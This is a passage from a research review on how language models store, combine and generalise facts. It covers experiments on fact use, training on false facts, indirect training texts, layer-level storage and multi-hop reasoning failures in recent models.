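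Kazemnejad and colleagues conclude that larger models are no better at applying their stored facts. However, larger models store more facts, so a constant gap between the percentage stored and the percentage used implies some improvement. If the gap were 10 percentage points, for example, the smallest model, which stores 34% of the facts, would use 71% of those (24/34), and the largest, which stores 44%, would use 77% (34/44).

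Changing the number of facts or wrong sentences used in training made little difference, so too little training on the task probably does not explain the models' failures. But when the test covered relations left out of training, accuracy fell sharply in every model. This suggests that the models had learned to apply particular kinds of facts rather than facts in general.

Part of the gap may come from the method. Training a soft prompt for each relation may have made the model favour certain answers, so some of the "known" facts may have been guesses. Learning the search task may also have made some facts inaccessible, although the learning rate was kept low to prevent this. Asking the trained models the original questions again would show whether they could still state the facts.

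### Training on false facts

Developers have tried to improve models by injecting facts, which means training the models on text or database records about people, places and organisations. Several of these models did better on other tasks, but the extra training could have helped for reasons unrelated to the facts. Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Does the Correctness of Factual Knowledge Matter*, tested whether the facts caused the improvement by injecting false versions of them.

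Researchers replaced names in 93% of 14.5 million Wikipedia paragraphs to make two false versions of the text. In one, each new name had the same type as the old one (Bill Gates became the CEO of Apple), and in the other it had a different type (Microsoft became the CEO). They trained a separate BERT model from scratch on the original text and on each false version, then trained each model further on a range of tasks.

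| Test | Original text | False names of the same type | False names of a different type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual probes (LAMA) | 28.18 | 11.62 | 10.34 |
| Finding names in text (CoNLL-2003) | 91.37 | 91.22 | 91.18 |
| Identifying relations in text (ACE2005) | 72.93 | 73.12 | 73.86 |
| Answering questions (Natural Questions) | 50.36 | 50.38 | 50.34 |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 88.58 | 88.40 | 88.23 |
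| General language tasks (GLUE) | 80.26 | 80.07 | 80.18 |

The models' scores fell on LAMA, so they had learned from the altered paragraphs. None of the differences on the other tests was statistically significant.

The researchers also altered the facts given to two models built to take in injected facts. ERNIE combines text with representations of names derived from a database, and K-Adapter trains an additional module on database facts. The only significant change was in ERNIE's score on FewRel, a test of identifying relations, which fell from 88.41 to 86.88 when the replacement names were of the same type and to 85.15 when they were of a different type. FewRel draws on the same database as ERNIE, so the researchers think answers had leaked into the injected facts.

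These results weaken claims that injected facts cause gains on other tasks. If a model does as well with false facts as with true ones, its gains cannot depend much on the facts being correct. The gains may instead come from practice in recognising names, or from more training on encyclopedic text. A developer who attributes gains to the facts should compare the model with one that received the same training with false facts.

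Stored facts may still be useful despite these results. Many of the tasks require little recall, since a model can find the names, or the relation between them, by reading the sentence. The false text also contained facts that a model could learn. In one published example, the text replaced Cicero with Lorde and Rome with Disney, and the model completed "Lorde was born in" with "Disney". Cohen and colleagues' models, which learned to read without names, are better evidence that reading does not require many stored facts.

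Cao and colleagues could also have missed a small effect. The GLUE scores varied enough across the five runs that a true difference of half a point could easily have gone undetected.

### Texts that teach a usable fact

How well a model can use a fact depends partly on the text it learned the fact from. In *Physics of Language Models*, models could answer questions about invented people only after training on varied biographies or on similar questions. But *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) suggests that different wordings of the same statement may not be enough.

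The experiment used 20 pairs of invented facts, such as the capital of Andoria and the animal it is famous for, and two kinds of text about them. The direct text stated each fact in ten wordings. The indirect text assigned a colour to each of several cities and then gave the colour of the country's capital, so a reader had to match the colours to identify the capital.

The researchers trained existing models on either the direct or the indirect text. Models trained on the direct text gave the right capital a much higher probability than a wrong one, but that probability was about the same after "is not" as after "is". BERT had made the same mistake, predicting "France" after "Paris is not the capital of". Models trained on the indirect text did distinguish "is" from "is not".

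The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on five further tests. Each prompt included five worked examples.

| Test | Llama 3 8B, direct text | Llama 3 8B, indirect text | Gemma 7B, direct text | Gemma 7B, indirect text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 |
| The same question with a choice of answers | 58.2 | 98.8 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 92.5 |
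| Which of two cities' animals runs faster? | 65.0 | 84.0 | 55.0 | 68.0 |
| Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 | 36.2 | 81.2 |

Testing only the first question would have shown no advantage for the indirect text. The improvement on the speed question is less impressive than it looks, especially for Gemma, because guessing between two animals is right half the time.

The difference was similar but smaller for real facts. Training Llama 3 8B on either kind of text about facts recently added to Wikipedia brought its accuracy on single facts to about 98%. On questions that combined several facts, accuracy was 61.3% with the direct text and 74.6% with the indirect text.

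Zhang and colleagues also investigated where the models had stored what they learned by resetting one layer after another to its earlier weights. After training on the direct text, answers to the simple question depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while the multiple-choice answers depended on changes in the lowest third. After training on the indirect text, both depended on the lowest third. The researchers conclude that the middle layers had stored only an association between words, while the lower layers had stored a usable fact.

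This suggested a remedy for direct text, which was to train the model, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers and train it again on the same text. With this method, Llama 3 8B's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3%, and its accuracy on the question about Andoria's capital rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. Training only the lowest third from the start had no such benefit, probably because those layers then learned the word association too.

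The indirect text may have worked mainly because it changed what the model has to predict. In the published example, the cities come first and the last word is a colour, so learning to predict "Paris" after "France" would not help. The researchers instead say that the text works because it removes the co-occurrence of country and capital, but it does so only within a passage. If the other cities vary at random, the correct one still appears with its country most often in the text as a whole.

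The indirect text also gives the model practice in connecting two statements, which several of the tests require. Researchers could check whether this practice explains the benefit by training a model on direct text about the test facts and indirect text about other countries. If it did as well on the harder questions, the benefit would come from practice rather than from how the model had stored the facts.

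### How a trained fact changes answers about its implications

Models sometimes do draw conclusions from a fact stated directly. After training on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model may answer "Japanese" when asked what people speak in John Doe's city. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, explain this with three groups of components, which are parts of the network's layers:

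- Informative components store the new fact as changes in their weights.
- Upstream components process the question into a form that brings out the stored fact.
- Downstream components turn the result into the answer, in this case by going from Tokyo to Japanese.

The researchers' earlier draft, *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, describes how to identify each group and is the source of the figures below. Giving an informative component its new weights while the rest of the network keeps the old ones should make the right answer more probable. A downstream component should help when it keeps its old weights but receives the input it would get in the trained model. Disabling an upstream component should do more harm when the later layers contain the new fact than when they do not. To save computation, the researchers estimated these effects from gradients.

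They tested the account on OLMo 7B with 20 invented people and 20 real cities. In one set of facts, the new fact was the first step of the inference, as in the John Doe example. In the other set, it was the second step, so the model learned which person was associated with a city, and the question described the city by one of its landmarks.

The researchers then removed the new fact from some of the layers by restoring their original weights. In another test, they kept the same layers fixed during training, so the model had to store the fact elsewhere. The table gives the average rank of the right answer. An average of 0 means the right answer always came first, and random guessing would give about 9.5.

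| Layers without the new fact | New first step: fact | New first step: implication | New second step: fact | New second step: implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First two-thirds, restored after training | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last third, restored after training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| First two-thirds, fixed during training | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
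| Last third, fixed during training | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

When the first two-thirds of the layers were frozen during training, the model still learned perfectly where John Doe lives, but it ranked the language of his city little better than chance. It had stored the fact too late in the network for the components that map cities to languages to use it. This is direct evidence that a model can state a fact without being able to use it in an inference, and that its ability to use the fact can depend on where it stores it.

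The results agree only partly with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found usable facts in the lowest layers. In OLMo, facts needed for the first step were also usable there, but facts needed for the second step had to be in the last third of the layers. The two teams used different models and training texts, and neither compared its set-up with the other's. It therefore seems premature to conclude that usable facts always belong in the lower layers.

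Feng and colleagues also asked how a model acquires the components it uses to draw conclusions. They suspected that a model learns these components when it is trained on an implication of a fact it has already learned. To test this, they invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and assigned an animal to each of 20 cities. If John Doe "dax" Tokyo, and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe "wug" the tiger.

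Researchers trained a language model on facts about 80 people and the implications of those facts, and then on facts alone about 20 new people. Whether the model could infer the implications for the new people depended on the order of the earlier training text. It drew the right conclusions if it had been trained on the facts before the implications, or on the two mixed together. It failed to do so if all the implications had come first, even though it had learned every statement about the original 80 people.

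In another experiment, the researchers tried to transfer the ability to draw conclusions without transferring the conclusions themselves. They took a model that knew the facts about the 80 people, trained it on the implications, and recorded the resulting change in its weights. They then added this change to a second model, which had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the conclusions that followed from the second model's own facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. The rank of the first model's conclusions also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30, so the change transferred some memorised answers.

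As a control, transferring the weight change from a model trained on the implications without the facts brought the original conclusions to a rank of 0.43 but left the second model's own conclusions near chance, at 8.38. Training on an implication can therefore teach a model either an isolated answer or a way of deriving answers, depending on what it already knows. If the model learns a way of deriving answers, its answer about John Doe depends both on the text about him and on the text about other people from which it learned to make the inference.

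### Two-step questions in models of 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments used models that are now old or small, but newer models still have trouble combining facts. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on chains of facts from Wikidata, with reasoning switched off so they could not write out the intermediate steps. The models could recall every fact in the chains, but they answered only 37% to 64% of the questions that required two facts and at most 12% of those that required four or more.

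If each further step succeeded as often as the first combination, the best of these models would get 0.64³, or 26%, of the four-step questions right. The actual results were worse, so longer chains seem to cause additional difficulty.

When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and among 16 misleading chains, all three models correctly answered at least 94% of the questions with up to three steps. The models could therefore make inferences over short chains, but often failed to do so with facts from memory. This suggests why written reasoning can help, since a model that writes down the intermediate answer can then read it from its own text. With six steps, Kimi's accuracy fell to 29% and the other two models were at chance, even with the facts in the prompt.

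Models can fail even when they find the first fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that models often retrieve the intermediate answer correctly but do not use it in their later layers. This resembles what happened in OLMo when the new fact was in the wrong layers for the next step.

More training on single facts may not solve this. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models answered up to 97% of single-fact questions about a held-out group of people. But they rarely answered questions that combined two facts, such as when someone's friend was born, even when they had correctly named the friend and given the friend's birthday. Zhao et al. (2025) likewise report in *From Style to Facts* that models struggled to apply newly trained facts in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar examples.

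A model can also lose the ability to combine facts while keeping the facts. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, gave models two-step questions whose intermediate answer had never appeared in a two-step training example. A standard network answered almost none of them. They also designed a network that explicitly passes the intermediate answer to a second round of processing. Two of its three versions answered almost all the questions when trained only to predict answers. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, the new design improved at first and then declined because it got worse at the second step, though it still recalled both facts.

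*KnowledgeBerg* (2026) tested current models on questions that require a complete set of facts and some reasoning about the set. Missing knowledge did not fully explain the errors. The aids tested at the time of answering reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

There is good evidence that models are still worse at combining facts than at recalling them, at least when they answer without written reasoning. These tests differ from the 2023 search task, so they do not show whether newer models would do better on it.

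### Facts that spread to related cases

Some facts, by contrast, influence answers about subjects that the training text never mentioned. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, call a fact active if it helps the model learn something beyond recalling that fact, and inert if the model can state it but cannot build on it in a given task.

To measure this, they took a relation the model had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer a random label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then trained the model on the labels of some places, presented as emblems in an invented novel, without mentioning continents. After learning that the emblem of Paris is a crab, the model may also give a crab as the emblem of Munich. Munich's emblem was not in the training data, so the model can get it right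 only by using information it had already stored about the two cities.

The researchers suspected that success would depend on how linearly readable the original relation was. A relation is linearly readable if a classifier that only weighs and adds up numbers from the model's internal state can predict the answer, such as Europe from the state for "Munich". They measured this before training on the labels, and always tested the classifier on subjects it had not been trained on.

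Across 70 relations, linear readability strongly predicted how well the labels spread to new subjects. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. All the models learned the training subjects' labels perfectly, so poor retention cannot explain why the labels failed to spread for some relations.

A model's ability to state the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. The table shows the results with other properties held constant.

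| Predictor of how well the labels spread | Held constant | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | Nothing | 0.87–0.92 |
| Linear readability | Recall of the original facts | 0.79–0.86 |
| Linear readability | Recall, number of answers, number of training subjects and subject frequency | 0.70–0.82 |
| Recall of the original facts | Linear readability | 0.40–0.58 |

The kind of label made little difference. In the smallest model, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 when words from 13 other categories replaced the animals.

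The models' errors also matched the classifier's answers more often than chance. If a model answered "zebra" for Munich, the researchers translated this back into Asia and checked whether Asia was among the classifier's top three answers for Munich. They divided the credit for an error among all the explanations that fitted it. The classifier's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers between subjects. The top three answers that the original model gave when asked directly accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

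However, the classifier and the label task are very similar. Both learn to sort some subjects into groups and then sort others, so their results should correlate strongly whenever subjects in the same group have similar internal states. Those states may also be similar for reasons other than the fact itself. For example, Munich and Paris might have similar states because they often appear in similar texts, even if the model did not use the fact that both are in Europe.

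Mehri and Schütze did not change linear readability, so they cannot establish that it causes facts to spread. Their control for frequency is also incomplete because it counts only how often a subject appears in training text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* found that linearity correlates more strongly with how often the subject and object appear together. A better test would train models on invented facts, vary how often each subject appears with its object, and measure both readability and the spread of new labels.

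Even so, the correct answers about Munich make it hard to measure reliance on training text. The experiment contains no supporting text for Munich's crab that could be deleted, but the answer still depends on training. The model also learned the label from at least four European places, so changing the answer might require removing the sentences about all of them, or the earlier text from which the model learned what Munich and Paris have in common.

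An inert fact creates the opposite problem. Deleting the text that says where John Doe lives could have a per-fact effect close to 1 without changing any answer about the language spoken in his city, because the model never used the fact to answer those questions. To measure how far a text's influence extends, researchers would have to retrain the model without that text and test it on the fact, its implications and related subjects.
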